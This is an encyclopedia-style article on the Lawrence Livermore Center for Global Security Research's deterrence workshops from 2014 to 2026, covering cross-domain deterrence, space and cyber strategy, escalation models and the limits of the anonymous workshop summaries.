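# Lawrence Livermore's CGSR workshops on cross-domain deterrence and emerging technology

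## The workshops: history, participants and published summaries

The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) is a policy research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. The laboratory founded it in 1996 to connect scientists with national security policymakers. Much of its public output comes from workshops where officials, military officers, scientists and academics discuss a problem of deterrence for a day or more. CGSR then publishes a summary without naming the speakers.

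The catalogue entry for the Center for Global Security Research's *The 2021 Defense Strategy Review and Modern Strategic Conflict* (2021) lists the sponsor as the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the U.S. Department of Energy in charge of the nuclear stockpile. Brad Roberts became the center's director in the spring of 2015, and an undated profile from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, *Brad Roberts*, lists him in that post. His deputy is Michael Albertson, a former official who worked on New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. *U.S. Future Options for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (Ibrahim, Long and Ford, 2026) lists Albertson as deputy director in September 2026.

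In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank*, Roberts explained why a weapons laboratory should host policy discussions. He wanted to help "rebuild the bridge between the technical and policy worlds", and he thought the national laboratories had become less able to supply technology in the national interest since the Cold War. CGSR also aims to develop younger experts. Livermore has a stake in these discussions because nuclear weapons are its main business. Roberts had earlier led the Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review at the Pentagon, and when he arrived at Livermore his book *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* was about to be published. This background is relevant when a summary concludes, as several do, that the United States needs more nuclear capability.

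### Basic terms

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act, either by threatening punishment or by making the attempt likely to fail (denial). During the Cold War, NATO faced stronger Soviet conventional forces and threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets attacked. Compellence means persuading someone to stop or reverse something already begun. *Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Notes* (Vince, 2015), which covers the first seminar, identifies both in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to the notes, Washington used a naval blockade, the threat of an air campaign and changes in its nuclear posture to compel Moscow to remove its missiles from Cuba, while its local naval superiority and nuclear forces deterred Moscow from escalating in reply.

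Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, spoke at CGSR's December 2024 conference. In his published remarks, *Deterrence in National Strategy* (2024), he pointed out that the Biden administration's 2022 National Security Strategy promised to "deter" cyberattacks, hostage taking and other things that were already happening. Ending them would be compellence rather than deterrence, and most strategists consider compellence harder. One reason, which Ford takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, is that the side that wants the change has to act.

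Extended deterrence is a promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The American guarantee to Japan is an example. A domain is a setting in which military force is used, so jamming a satellite is an action in the space domain. Vince lists land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and adds "under the land" and "under the sea". Many of the summaries also treat nuclear weapons as a domain. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. Two countries whose missile submarines would survive any surprise attack gain little by striking first.

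### From new domains to three nuclear powers

The table gives the main deterrence workshops since 2014, with a gap for 2021 and 2022.

| Date | Title | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| November 18–19, 2014 | Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar (first) | How nuclear, conventional, cyber and space threats interact |
| November 17, 2015 | 2nd Annual Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar | Defining the concept; coercion before a crisis; escalation |
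| November 15–17, 2016 | Towards Integrated Strategic Deterrence (third) | Tabletop exercise on the defence of a Baltic ally |
| October 25–26, 2017 | Multi-Domain Deterrence Table Top Exercise and Meeting | Tabletop exercise |
| November 13–14, 2018 | Multi-Domain Strategic Competition (fifth) | Long-term competition with Russia and China |
| November 20–21, 2019 | Winning Conventional Regional Wars Against Nuclear-Armed Adversaries (sixth) | How each side expects to win |
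| December 15–17, 2020 | The 2021 Defense Strategy Review and Modern Strategic Conflict (seventh) | Regional wars and the control of escalation |
| December 5–6, 2023 | Long-Term Competition and Nuclear Deterrence | Whether and how to compete in nuclear weapons |
| December 11, 2024 | CGSR conference | Included a panel on deterrence in US national strategy |
| December 9–10, 2025 | The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance | The relative strength of the United States, Russia and China |

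The Center for Global Security Research doesn't number the 2017 exercise in its list of events, but it falls between the third and fifth meetings, so it was presumably the fourth. The later meetings are harder to number because the 2023 and 2025 summaries, unlike the older ones, carry no number on their title pages or in their opening paragraphs. These meetings share the season, format and subject of the numbered workshops, so it seems reasonable to treat them as part of the same series under a looser name. If the pattern holds, the next would be in December 2026.

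The centre also held a workshop in February 2026, which *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) summarises. It issued reading lists for two more meetings. *Back from the Brink?* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) is for a May workshop on diplomacy between Washington, Moscow and Beijing, and *Deterrence Adaptation and the Strategy of Denial* (Albertson, 2026) is for a dialogue with a tabletop exercise from June 30 to July 1. CGSR runs separate workshops on outer space, on cyberspace (the subject of the Center for Global Security Research's *Strategic Competition In Cyberspace*) and on AI. Livermore also sponsors a yearly symposium with Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. *Strategic Weapons in the 21st Century* (Hoell, Wesson and colleagues, 2025) describes the 19th symposium.

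The first seminar covered how satellites and computer networks affect deterrence theory, which strategists had built around nuclear weapons. Within a year attention was shifting to particular rivals. Juarez (2016) reports in *2015 Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Report* that participants in the second seminar thought Russia and China were arguably ahead of the United States in combining military and other means of pressure. By the third seminar, participants preferred the term "integrated strategic deterrence" to "cross-domain deterrence". In 2018 the topic was competition itself, and participants were unsure of its purpose. Durkalec, Gasser and Shykov (2018) report in *Multi-Domain Strategic Competition* that two American strategy documents listed over a dozen different purposes for it.

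*Winning Conventional Regional Wars Against Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Cortino, Durkalec and colleagues, 2019) summarises the 2019 workshop. It borrows war-game colours, calling Russia and China Red, the United States Blue and US allies Green. A "theory of victory" is a side's account of how it could get what it wants from a war without unbearable losses. The summary argues that Red's theory was to seize territory quickly, threaten terrible harm in response to any attempt to take it back, and count on caring more about the outcome than Washington did. Blue appeared to have no such theory, and the workshop endorsed the warning of the National Defense Strategy Commission, an expert panel, that the United States could lose such a war if it were fought then. *The 2021 Defense Strategy Review and Modern Strategic Conflict* (Budlong, Marcinek and colleagues, 2021) summarises the following year's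 workshop, which drew on the same concern in its advice for the next defence review.

By 2023 China's nuclear build-up had become a central topic at the workshops. In *Long-Term Competition and Nuclear Deterrence*, Péczeli, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) wrote that the United States had to decide whether to accept the loss of its long-standing nuclear superiority over China.

Two years later, Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* that the overall balance among the three powers had shifted over the past decade to the disadvantage of the United States and its allies. They wrote that China and Russia had improved their positions while Washington had mostly chosen not to compete, and they expected the erosion to continue for another decade. They pointed to the American nuclear posture for protecting allies, which had changed little since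 1991 while Russia modernised its regional nuclear weapons and China built up regional missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. They added that the United States probably could not add new or more nuclear weapons to its arsenal before the 2040s.

The same summary gives reasons to treat this verdict with caution. It calls the word "balance" misleading because there is no equilibrium that all three would accept, and says that analysts tend to count what they can but have trouble assessing what matters. The United States and its allies still have huge advantages in some areas. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing reportedly think the trend favours them, but they also appear to fear that an American first strike could destroy much of their nuclear forces. The verdict is therefore a judgement about the direction of change, and the summary describes that judgement as more art than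 science.

The experts disagreed on the most important question, whether the United States had the ability and the resolve to prevail in a war. Some judged that it had both, some that it had only one, and some that it had neither. Arroyo and colleagues nevertheless report that all agreed on the urgent need for remedial action. This agreement may reflect how serious the problem is, or it may reflect which experts attended. The 2019 workshop had reached a similarly pessimistic view of a regional war six years earlier.

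### Who attends

The meetings are small. About 80 people came in November 2018. A February 2019 workshop on extended deterrence had 65 participants, including 10 from allied countries in Europe and 12 from those in the Asia-Pacific (Center for Global Security Research, *"Compete, Deter, and Win" in a Trans-Regional Perspective*, 2019). The January 2024 workshop on AI drew over 50 (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI*, 2024). A joint meeting with the National Defense University, a Pentagon college, had more than 40 (Bernstein and Roberts, *Exploring the Requirements of Integrated Strategic Deterrence*). Participants usually come from government, the armed forces, the laboratories, think tanks and universities, and some people from industry attended the early seminars.

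Ford's remarks are a rare account from a named speaker. CGSR asked his panel whether and how a National Security Strategy should address deterrence, how well the Biden administration had done so, and what the incoming Trump administration should do. Ford criticized the 2022 strategy. He had counted 42 uses of "deter" in its 48 pages, against more than 100 in the 41 pages of Ronald Reagan's 1987 strategy, where almost all concerned Soviet threats. He also called it "intellectually lazy" to use national security language to advance domestic policy.

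CGSR describes its work as nonpartisan, which is compatible with inviting a sharp partisan. But readers of an anonymous summary, unlike listeners, could not weigh Ford's criticism knowing that he had served the other party's president. He was also a CGSR insider, listed among the staff on its *Thrust Areas* page as a non-resident fellow in 2024. He and Albertson both contributed to the 2026 report by Ibrahim and colleagues, which came out of a workshop run by other institutions. The group is fairly close-knit, so agreement within it counts for less than the same agreement among strangers would.

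In February 2019, Roberts presented the main findings of the 2018 workshop to Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that brings outside research to military planners, according to NSI's *The Rewards and Risks of Multi-Domain Strategic Competition* (2019).

### From discussion to summary

Before a workshop, CGSR staff usually prepare a list of key questions, two to four more for each panel, and an annotated bibliography. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Cheesman and colleagues, 2025), the bibliography for the December 2025 workshop, covers nine panels and a closing roundtable. It draws heavily on American and allied think tanks such as RAND, but also includes an anthology from the libertarian Cato Institute. The questions steer the discussion to some extent. One panel in 2025 had to consider whether Blue could "rapidly close gaps" in its regional strike forces,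 a question that presupposes the gaps exist.

Participants speak on a not-for-attribution basis. In 2014 this was the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but may not say who said it. This lets officials raise ideas that their employers have not approved. Some of the discussions have never been made public. Although CGSR now describes its work as entirely unclassified, the first seminar had a second day of classified briefings, which Vince left out of his notes. *Towards Integrated Strategic Deterrence* (Jacobson 2017) mentions that the third had a classified morning with allies and a classified afternoon for Americans only, but it covers neither. This is a serious gap for space and cyber weapons because, according to the public summaries, secrecy keeps even specialists from knowing what the weapons can do.

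Each summary condenses two days of discussion into a dozen or so pages. Juarez and Jacobson were graduate student researchers at the centre when they wrote theirs. Larger teams have prepared the recent summaries, and Roberts was one of nine authors in December 2025. Vince wrote that he had taken "significant editorial license" to protect speakers and group comments by theme, apologised for any changes of meaning, and warned that the result was not a consensus. The disclaimers have since changed. The 2018 summary attributes its views to the participants, but the 2023 and 2025 summaries attribute theirs to "authors", which makes it less clear whose conclusions the key takeaways are.

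The summaries are good evidence of which arguments people close to American nuclear policy were debating at a given date, but much weaker evidence of how many people held a view. When Arroyo and colleagues write that "some" expected the United States to prevail, the word could mean three people or thirty. They also state that the "vast majority" of the American deterrence community regards allies as essential, but cite no survey. It helps to check who each view is attributed to. The 2025 proposal for a separate US Cyber Force comes from "one panelist", while the finding that older ideas about defending Taiwan no longer suffice is attributed to "participants". Many of the key takeaways are stated as fact, without attribution.

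The summaries can report a claim without establishing that it is true, as a one-sided passage in the 2014 notes shows. The notes list nine premises behind proposals for "minimum deterrence", the idea that a small nuclear arsenal is enough, and report the observation that all nine are "demonstrably false". They include no reply from anyone who holds these premises. One premise is that missile submarines will stay invulnerable for the foreseeable future. The notes go on to say only that this is not certain, which is a much weaker objection.

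The summaries do record dissent, though not always near the front. In the 2023 summary, the account of one panel describes the Biden administration's sweeping idea of competition as dangerous, a fantasy that "flirts with nuclear war". That argument is missing from the first four pages, where the key takeaways conclude that the risks of a more competitive response are manageable and much smaller than the risks of not competing.

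The summaries of 2016, 2019 and 2020 describe participants as coming from the United States and allied countries, with international organisations also present in 2016. These descriptions exclude Russian and Chinese officials. The 2015 summary is vaguer and mentions only "a number of foreign experts". The summaries draw Russian and Chinese views from the work of specialists who read the two countries' military writings or, in the case of China in 2023, interviewed experts there. It is harder to tell whether opponents of nuclear deterrence attended, because the summaries don't name participants.

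## Cross-domain deterrence and its application to space and cyberspace

The first seminar, in November 2014, began with a working definition of cross-domain deterrence as deterring an action in one domain with a threat in another. Vince adds that the threat need not be military and may involve economic sanctions or diplomatic and political tools. An example would be a threat to freeze a country's foreign assets if it attacks American satellites.

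Juarez (2016), in *2015 Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Bibliography*, credits the first working definition of cross-domain deterrence in the academic literature to James Dawkins, an Air Force colonel who wrote in 2009 about deterring China in 2035. A year later, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained that a threat might have to cross domains because countries have unequal stakes in space and cyberspace, so a threat confined to either may not be credible. For example, a country that relies little on satellites has little to fear from losing them.

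### Two test cases

The Cuban missile crisis only partly fits this definition, since only the effort to keep Moscow from escalating counts as deterrence. The United States backed its action at sea with nuclear forces, a threat from another domain, but it also had local naval superiority, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear threat added.

The cyber attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges fits less well. According to Vince's notes, the attackers wanted to delay the nuclear programme, not to deter Iran. The delay gave economic sanctions more time to work and increased the pressure on Iran to negotiate. The notes call this an example of using cyber attacks with other measures to create "deterrence effects", but Iran was already enriching uranium, so by the seminar's own distinction the pressure was compellence.

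The notes also suggest that the attack may have aimed to reassure Israel and so deter it from bombing Iran. That does cross domains, but if the attack restrained Israel, it did so by making an air strike less urgent, not through a threat. The attack also had a drawback, because Iran stepped up its own cyber attacks afterwards.

On the last panel of the day, a speaker proposed replacing "deterrence" with the broader idea of influence, because governments often try to compel. Most attendees were reluctant to give up the narrow meaning.

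### Was the problem new?

Critics at the early meetings doubted that cross-domain deterrence was new. Two ideas central to nuclear deterrence, striking what an enemy values and gaining an advantage by attacking first, came from the early age of air power. In 2015 some participants said that the subject seemed new only because cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons were fairly new, while the task of deterring particular acts with the available tools had not changed. Others wondered whether the true purpose was to coordinate the different instruments of American power, which is as much a problem of organisation as of deterrence.

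Another objection was that discussions of domains tended to classify an action by where it came from, although an adversary cares more about what the action does. A nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. According to the 2014 notes, this could be called a nuclear attack, an electromagnetic attack or something close to a cyber attack. A rule that matches threats to domains is little help with an event that belongs to three of them. Still, the means can matter. Durkalec and colleagues give nuclear use as the example. A small nuclear weapon and a large conventional bomb might destroy the same bridge, but few governments would treat them alike.

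The reply in 2014 was that governments now have more means available, with more links between them, and face more actors with different strengths and vulnerabilities. Older theory concentrated on ends and usually assumed that the means were nuclear. Vince's notes illustrate why the choice of means matters. Sending aircraft to a threatened region changes the military balance but shows limited resolve, because the aircraft can leave quickly. Sending ground troops may hardly change the balance, but it signals a commitment to defend the territory. The example is a good argument for studying means, but because it involves two old domains, it also supports the critics who said the problem was old.

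A research group at the University of California, San Diego, had covered similar ground four months earlier. Deterring Complex Threats' *Cross-Domain Deterrence Workshop* (2014) summarises its July meeting. The group also distinguished ends from means, and its research included the question of when a change of means matters. It suggested that cross-domain deterrence differs from classical deterrence if both sides face new problems. The challenger looks for ways to disturb the existing order without causing a catastrophe, and the defender has to choose a response where no taboos exist yet. Participants also noted that the terms "challenger" and "defender" present the United States favourably, although it could itself be the challenger when it used cyber capabilities in Iran.

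The San Diego group had trouble applying the concept to Ukraine, where Russia had recently annexed Crimea. The concept allowed three readings of the crisis, which makes it difficult to test. Some participants thought the crisis could count as a failure of American deterrence, while others replied that Washington had never set out to deter those actions. A third reading credited American pressure with keeping Russia out of eastern Ukraine. Jacobson's account of the 2016 seminar undermines this last reading, since it describes Russia's use of tanks, missiles and artillery to support rebels there.

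### From "cross-domain" to "integrated"

In November 2015 participants still had no authoritative definition of cross-domain deterrence, and a year later many found the term too nebulous to apply rigorously. Bernstein and Roberts used the preferred replacement, "integrated strategic deterrence", in the title of their 2017 report. The new term shifted attention from matching a threat in one domain to an act in another toward planning all the instruments of power together, including diplomacy, information and economic pressure. The 2015 seminar used US Special Operations Command's definition of integration, which is applying resources from several sources coherently so that their effects reinforce one another.

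Replacing the term "cross-domain" with "integrated" resolved little. In *Space in 21st Century Conflict*, Pearl (2018) quotes a participant at a January 2018 workshop who said that the cross-domain idea was useful for thinking your way into the problem, "but not out of it". Participants were nearly as critical of the new term, observing that most people in the US defence community said "integrated" when they meant "comprehensive". A comprehensive approach uses every tool, while integration implies that the tools achieve more together than separately, and nobody had explained how this would work for the American military.

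The Biden administration later adopted "integrated deterrence" as its slogan, but academic work still uses the older wording. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) argues for "cross-domain strategies" against hostile acts short of open war. These would add reassurance, international norms and economic interdependence to the usual threats and defences.

Cross-domain deterrence also faced practical obstacles. Juarez describes American agencies as "stovepiped", meaning that information moves up and down each hierarchy but not easily between them. Participants proposed exchanging staff and running exercises that simulate bureaucratic delay. They also discussed merging the Pentagon's separate reviews of nuclear weapons, missile defence and general strategy, but expected resistance because each capability has its own backers.

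Secrecy and a general lack of knowledge about space and cyber weapons made cooperation harder. In the 2016 tabletop exercise, team leaders had to combine proposals from separate domain teams, which proved hard. Secrecy also weakens deterrence directly, because a capability cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. The San Diego group wondered whether Washington had deterrence in mind when it declassified a set of satellites that observe other satellites.

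Participants thought Russia and China were ahead in cross-domain deterrence. They said Russia had worked on it since 1999, when NATO's precision bombing in Kosovo alarmed Moscow, and had developed an information strategy that spanned peacetime, crisis and war. Jacobson adds that Russia had put its air, air-defence and space forces under one command. China's "Three Warfares" combined legal argument, public opinion and psychological pressure, and Chinese strategy treated deterrence and compellence together, while Americans separated them.

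These are outsiders' readings, and the summaries contain reasons to doubt them. In 2015, participants still knew little about how Beijing had decided to destroy a satellite in a 2007 test, or whether it had foreseen the debris the test left in orbit. Durkalec and colleagues report that integration within the Chinese military was not as close as many feared, which may make a coherent doctrine hard to carry out.

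### Five ways to protect a satellite

The 2015 seminar considered five strategies for deterring attacks on satellites and computer networks. Suppose a rival jams an American communications satellite during a crisis by overwhelming its signal with radio noise. The jamming kills nobody, and its effects end when the operator turns off the transmitter.

Under a counterforce strategy, the United States would destroy the rival's weapons for attacking satellites and networks, perhaps pre-emptively. In this case it would attack the jammer. Juarez notes that this strategy might be easier to implement against severe attacks than minor ones and might lack credibility. Bombing a jammer on the rival's own soil would be a much more serious act than the jamming.

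A counter-value strategy threatens something the rival prizes in another domain, such as a major port. It most closely matches the 2014 definition, and it addresses the problem that rivals may value their satellites less than Americans value theirs. Juarez lists no specific drawback, but an obvious one is that a disproportionate threat, such as destroying a port over a jammed signal, would be hard to believe.

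Tit-for-tat would mean jamming one of the rival's satellites in return. Participants thought this feasible but expected it to bring only small benefits, because the rival would lose less. This weakness of tit-for-tat may shrink with time. Durkalec and colleagues noted in 2018 that China's growing dependence on space seemed to be reducing its advantage.

Deterrence by denial means that a rival gains nothing from jamming a satellite if US forces can switch to another satellite or a ground link. Washington then does not have to decide whether to retaliate, but it must have bought the spare capacity beforehand. Speakers in 2014 also saw a moral hazard, since very effective resilience might make a country feel invincible and less willing to exercise restraint.

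Under a strategy of ambiguity, the United States would stress that attacks on satellites can have unpredictable consequences that the attacker would regret. According to the 2014 notes, uncertainty about effects already made governments cautious in the newer domains, which gives this approach some support. But ambiguity is poorly suited to deterring jamming, which is familiar and easy to stop.

Denial therefore looks like the most usable response to satellite jamming. The 2018 space workshop reached a compatible view by sorting attacks by severity. The most severe were nuclear explosions in orbit and the widespread use of destructive anti-satellite weapons, either of which could spoil space for everyone. Participants thought doctrines limiting destructive attacks might deter these best. Against selective strikes meant to stop American forces from operating abroad, they favoured resilience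 backed by some offensive weapons. They saw little chance of deterring low-level harassment, which was already routine, unless the United States became belligerent enough to endanger its standing as a steward of space.

One argument made in 2015 was that Washington should draw a similar line in cyberspace, trying to deter only serious breaches, such as the theft of records from the federal government's personnel office, and giving much lower priority to incidents like the hack of the dating site Ashley Madison.

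### The case against "space deterrence"

The 2014 notes include an argument that the phrase "space deterrence" is both wrong and dangerous. It is wrong, on this view, because deterrence works across domains and in the minds of adversaries. A government considering an attack on a satellite is usually thinking about a conflict on Earth. The phrase is dangerous because it encourages bad decisions, such as keeping vulnerable satellites that invite attack or drawing red lines that nobody believes. American policy called the use of space vital to the national interest, but the notes raise the question of whether anyone would go to war to protect a satellite. They describe the idea that a president would automatically use force over interference in space as "both foolish and dangerous".

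The notes favour the layered approach in a Pentagon directive of October 2012. The United States would promote norms of responsible behaviour and build coalitions for collective security in space. It would also prepare its forces to operate with damaged or missing satellites, and keep the ability to respond with any element of national power. A potential attacker would then be unsure of the military benefit, the international reaction and its own control over what followed. The directive also sought to make an attack in space a decision for heads of government instead of local commanders.

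Deterrence could still fail because disabling a satellite may seem trivial compared with other acts of war, especially if the attack is hard to trace and does no lasting damage. For that reason, the notes rank resilience above deterrence.

*Space Cybersecurity Norms* (2023) expects hardening to fail against a determined cyber attack by the most capable adversaries. This only partly conflicts with the 2014 view of resilience, because hardening tries to stop an attack from succeeding, whereas resilience in the 2014 sense means carrying on after one has succeeded. The paper recommends combining norms and the threat of punishment with letting potential attackers benefit so much from American space systems that they would lose by disrupting them.

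The first Trump administration returned to explicit threats. Its National Security Strategy declared "unfettered access" to space a vital interest and promised to answer attacks in a domain of America's choosing. One participant in the 2018 workshop said this wording was meant to fix the hollowness of earlier statements, but others debated whether a threat to respond in another domain would still seem hollow. The firmer wording leaves open the question from 2014 of whether a president would actually fight. Pearl also found that some people still used "space deterrence" to mean protecting satellites, while others meant using space to strengthen deterrence in general.

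### Cyberspace and persistent engagement

Speakers in 2014 expected a serious cyber attack to come with a conventional war or just before one. They thought it would slow the American response while the attacker seized its objective, and that it would be easy to attribute. By 2018 attention had moved to steady espionage, data theft and election interference below the level of armed conflict.

*Cyberspace, Information Strategy and International Security* (Kerr, Loss and Genzoli, 2018) summarises a February workshop where participants struggled with the term "cyber-deterrence". Some used it for deterring cyber attacks and others for using cyber means to deter something else. Several participants argued that deterrence is the wrong strategy below a certain level of conflict because adversaries in cyberspace are in constant contact.

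Three weeks later, US Cyber Command published a vision along these lines. Its approach, "persistent engagement", is to operate continually outside American networks to challenge and disrupt hostile activity.

Durkalec and colleagues found opinion divided that November. "Deterrence adapters" wanted to keep the concept of deterrence and rely on stronger defences and norms, with special attention to protecting nuclear forces and their communications from cyber attack. "Paradigm smashers" preferred to seek dominance and degrade an adversary's capabilities, a view close to Cyber Command's. "Synthesizers" also wanted to disrupt adversaries, but ultimately to deter them from certain actions.

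The Center for Global Security Research's summary of a July 2019 workshop explains why deterrence is hard to adapt to cyberspace. Deterrence by punishment requires a clear threshold, but states' past behaviour showed no settled link between a provocation and a cyber response. A government can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it reveals too much about a cyber weapon, the target may find and fix the weakness it exploits. Even a scheduled software update can fix that weakness by accident. Deterrence by denial is also difficult because attacks are cheap and attackers often cannot tell how good the defences are. Some participants thought that AI and more active defences might eventually shift the balance.

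Persistent engagement also had drawbacks. The faster pace could exhaust operators and use up cyber tools more quickly than the military could develop them. Allies might see a double standard, since it was unclear whether Washington would tolerate them operating in American networks.

Participants said official thinking combined persistent engagement below the threshold of armed conflict with deterrence above it. Some worried that a country that found an American intruder in its systems could not tell which purpose the intrusion served. Others believed the target would make the purpose obvious. The worry seems better founded for systems that matter in both peace and war, such as an electricity grid, and a mistake there would be most dangerous in a crisis. Participants also found no agreed way to measure whether persistent engagement, deterrence or norms had reduced hostile activity.

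The war in Ukraine supplied some early evidence. Williams, Henderson and Rand (2022), in *Strategy and Statecraft in Cyberspace*, report that American teams had studied Russian malware in countries facing regular Russian intrusions, and that Microsoft had helped Ukraine strengthen its defences before the invasion. Russia's cyber campaign was less dramatic than expected, but the workshop took place within three months of the invasion, too early to rule out other explanations. The case is also better evidence about preparation than about deterrence, because Russia attacked anyway. Williams and colleagues called cyber operations "weak contributors" to deterrence, with perishable and uncertain benefits, and thought they should support conventional operations, not replace them.

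### The judgement of December 2025

Arroyo and colleagues applied the same description to cyberspace and outer space. Their main reasons were that governments have difficulty making open threats with these capabilities and that the capabilities would probably not stay useful for long in a major war.

The panel on the subject judged that punishment had proved ineffective in cyberspace. Defenders soon discover and neutralise cyber weapons, and even when the United States can identify an attacker, it seldom produces a response that is both timely and politically acceptable.

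Fear of nuclear escalation no longer protects satellites as it once did. Planners had long assumed that an attack on key satellites would signal nuclear escalation. They kept this assumption after the 1991 Gulf War, when satellites became central to conventional fighting, even though it did not fit limited, reversible or deniable attacks well. Adversaries have increasingly concluded that they can disable American satellites without setting off a catastrophe. American forces depend on satellites for navigation, communications and missile warning, and many of these satellites could not survive a sustained attack.

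Most of the proposed remedies are forms of denial. The panel criticised the American focus on placing many satellites in low orbits, which bring vulnerabilities that higher orbits reduce. It wanted more attention to deception, dividing functions among different satellites and replacing lost ones. It also blamed poor planning on excessive classification and a shortage of space and cyber strategists. One panelist proposed the separate Cyber Force mentioned earlier to address the staffing and organisational problems in cyberspace.

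The panel also called for credible means of attacking adversaries' space systems. This resembles the counterforce and tit-for-tat options of 2015, but the prospects may be better now that adversaries use their own satellites to project power. The summary's stated goal is "superiority", meaning an advantage that lasts long enough to be useful in an operation, and it rejects the more ambitious aim of supremacy. Another panel at the same workshop advised the United States not to let its strategic forces rely too heavily on space or cyberspace.

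## How conflict could escalate across domains

In the 1960s, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn produced the best-known model of escalation, a ladder with 44 rungs that ran from a crisis made up mostly of hostile gestures to an all-out nuclear exchange. Some steps between rungs, above all the first use of a nuclear weapon, were thresholds that both sides would probably notice. Planners could use the ladder to work out where a conflict stood, what a rival might do next and how either side could de-escalate.

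According to Vince, the escalation ladder helped frame Cold War thinking but is inadequate for a conflict that spans several domains. A single ladder works best if both sides rank actions in roughly the same order, and they may not. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States attacked Iraq's electric grid to weaken its armed forces, but critics saw this as a disproportionate attack on the population.

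### Ladders, lattices and a vortex

One proposed replacement was a set of parallel ladders, one for each domain. Each ladder would have thresholds for harassment, armed conflict and major war, so that a planner could find acts of roughly equal intensity across domains. Some ladders would be taller than others, since the worst cyber attack may do less harm than the worst nuclear one.

A lattice adds domains as a second dimension, so a conflict can move sideways between domains as well as up in intensity. Geography can be a third dimension, because an attack on an ally's territory differs from the same attack on the homeland. The "escalation vortex" adds timing and sequence. It is a surface on which height represents intensity, and a conflict can move around it from domain to domain as it intensifies. A version with further dimensions for culture and psychology was labeled "Escalatory String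 Theory", and Vince acknowledges in the notes that so many dimensions could make decisions needlessly complex.

The shape of the vortex would depend on when a country expects to use nuclear weapons. Some countries might use them early to end a war quickly, and others only as a last resort. Others fall in between and might use them throughout a war, or occasionally in repeated attempts to stop it. Vince thinks the danger is greatest when two adversaries have very different views on when to use them and don't realise it.

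At the Center for Global Security Research's December 2020 workshop, some still defended Kahn's escalation ladder, arguing that abandoning it could mean losing a framework for thinking about escalation, de-escalation and the end of a war, much of which applies in any domain. But Kahn's model does not deal well with actions that are hard to attribute. According to the workshop summary, Russia, China and North Korea believe that they can get away with more if they hide an action, deny it or delay its attribution, and an attack that takes six months to trace may no longer provoke much of a response.

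The 2014 notes also sketch a way to put a number on the risk of escalation:

escalation risk = (chance that an act crosses a threshold × chance that the conflict spreads to another domain) ÷ fear factor

The fear factor is how strongly an adversary believes that its opponent has more capability in reserve and is prepared to use it. As an invented example, suppose an act has a 0.4 chance of crossing a threshold and a 0.5 chance of spreading the conflict, and the fear factor is 2. The risk is 0.4 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.10. If the fear factor is only 0.1, the risk is 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the index is at best a score for comparing situations.

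The terms are not based on data, and the notes give no scale for measuring fear. They suggest running many digital games to test such ideas. Kahn defended numbers as the only accurate way to communicate even intuitive notions. But he also warned, in a passage the Hudson Institute quotes, of their "unfortunate effect of giving an appearance of great certainty".

The index is also based on the assumption that more fear always means less risk. According to the same notes, however, taking away an adversary's options may make it either back down or escalate wherever it can still act.

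### The Baltic exercise of 2016

In the third seminar's tabletop exercise, two teams worked out how the United States and NATO should defend a Baltic ally against Russia. The first move was set before any fighting, as military tension rose quickly. The second was set during combat, after Russia had used nuclear weapons in a limited way to end the war on its own terms. Each team had a group for each domain and others for the whole of government, under one American and one allied leader. Nobody played Russia, and the observers assigned to the Russian side only commented when the teams presented their decisions.

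Jacobson reports that the teams found it hardest to respond to pressure short of war. NATO members might not agree on steps that some considered too escalatory, even if they were needed to prepare for worse. The teams also held themselves to international norms that Russia was breaking, and they kept looking for a way out while their forces took losses and Russia showed no sign of stopping. Participants concluded that visible caution could embolden Moscow and that an earlier, firmer response could strengthen deterrence. They also wanted governments to use peacetime to plan their messages to an adversary.

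The exercise is decent evidence about the difficulties on the NATO side. It can't show that firmness would have worked, because there was no Russian player to back down or retaliate. Two teams are also too few to separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of the people on the team.

A wargame that CGSR built around its February 2026 workshop had a similar opening but included active opponents. Russia moved into a Baltic state and later used four nuclear weapons against NATO, while crises developed in Korea and over Taiwan. Before the meeting, participants completed 106 playthroughs as the United States, with AI playing the other countries. At the workshop, people played all sides, and specialists took some of the Russian, Chinese and North Korean roles.

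The results only partly support the lesson of 2016. Buchanan and colleagues report that half of the American players escalated at the first decision point, mostly by conventional means. Opposing players took this restraint as weakness, and the decision not to answer Russia with nuclear weapons encouraged more risk-taking in Asia. But experts playing Russia said their worst case was for NATO to keep fighting conventionally, which would wear Russia down without giving it the dramatic escalation that might split the alliance. American escalation sometimes worked and sometimes failed disastrously, and no course of action was consistently best.

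Several participants in the game also feared that France, whose aircraft carrier Russia had sunk with nuclear weapons, would retaliate on its own. Moscow would probably treat a French nuclear strike as an American one. The 2016 scenario may have hidden this problem.

### New technology and crisis stability

At the November 2018 workshop, one panel considered whether future crises would be less stable than past ones. In Durkalec and colleagues' account, the argument that they would be starts with command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country that attacks a communications network to slow an enemy's aircraft might also cut the enemy's link to its nuclear missiles. The enemy could then mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one.

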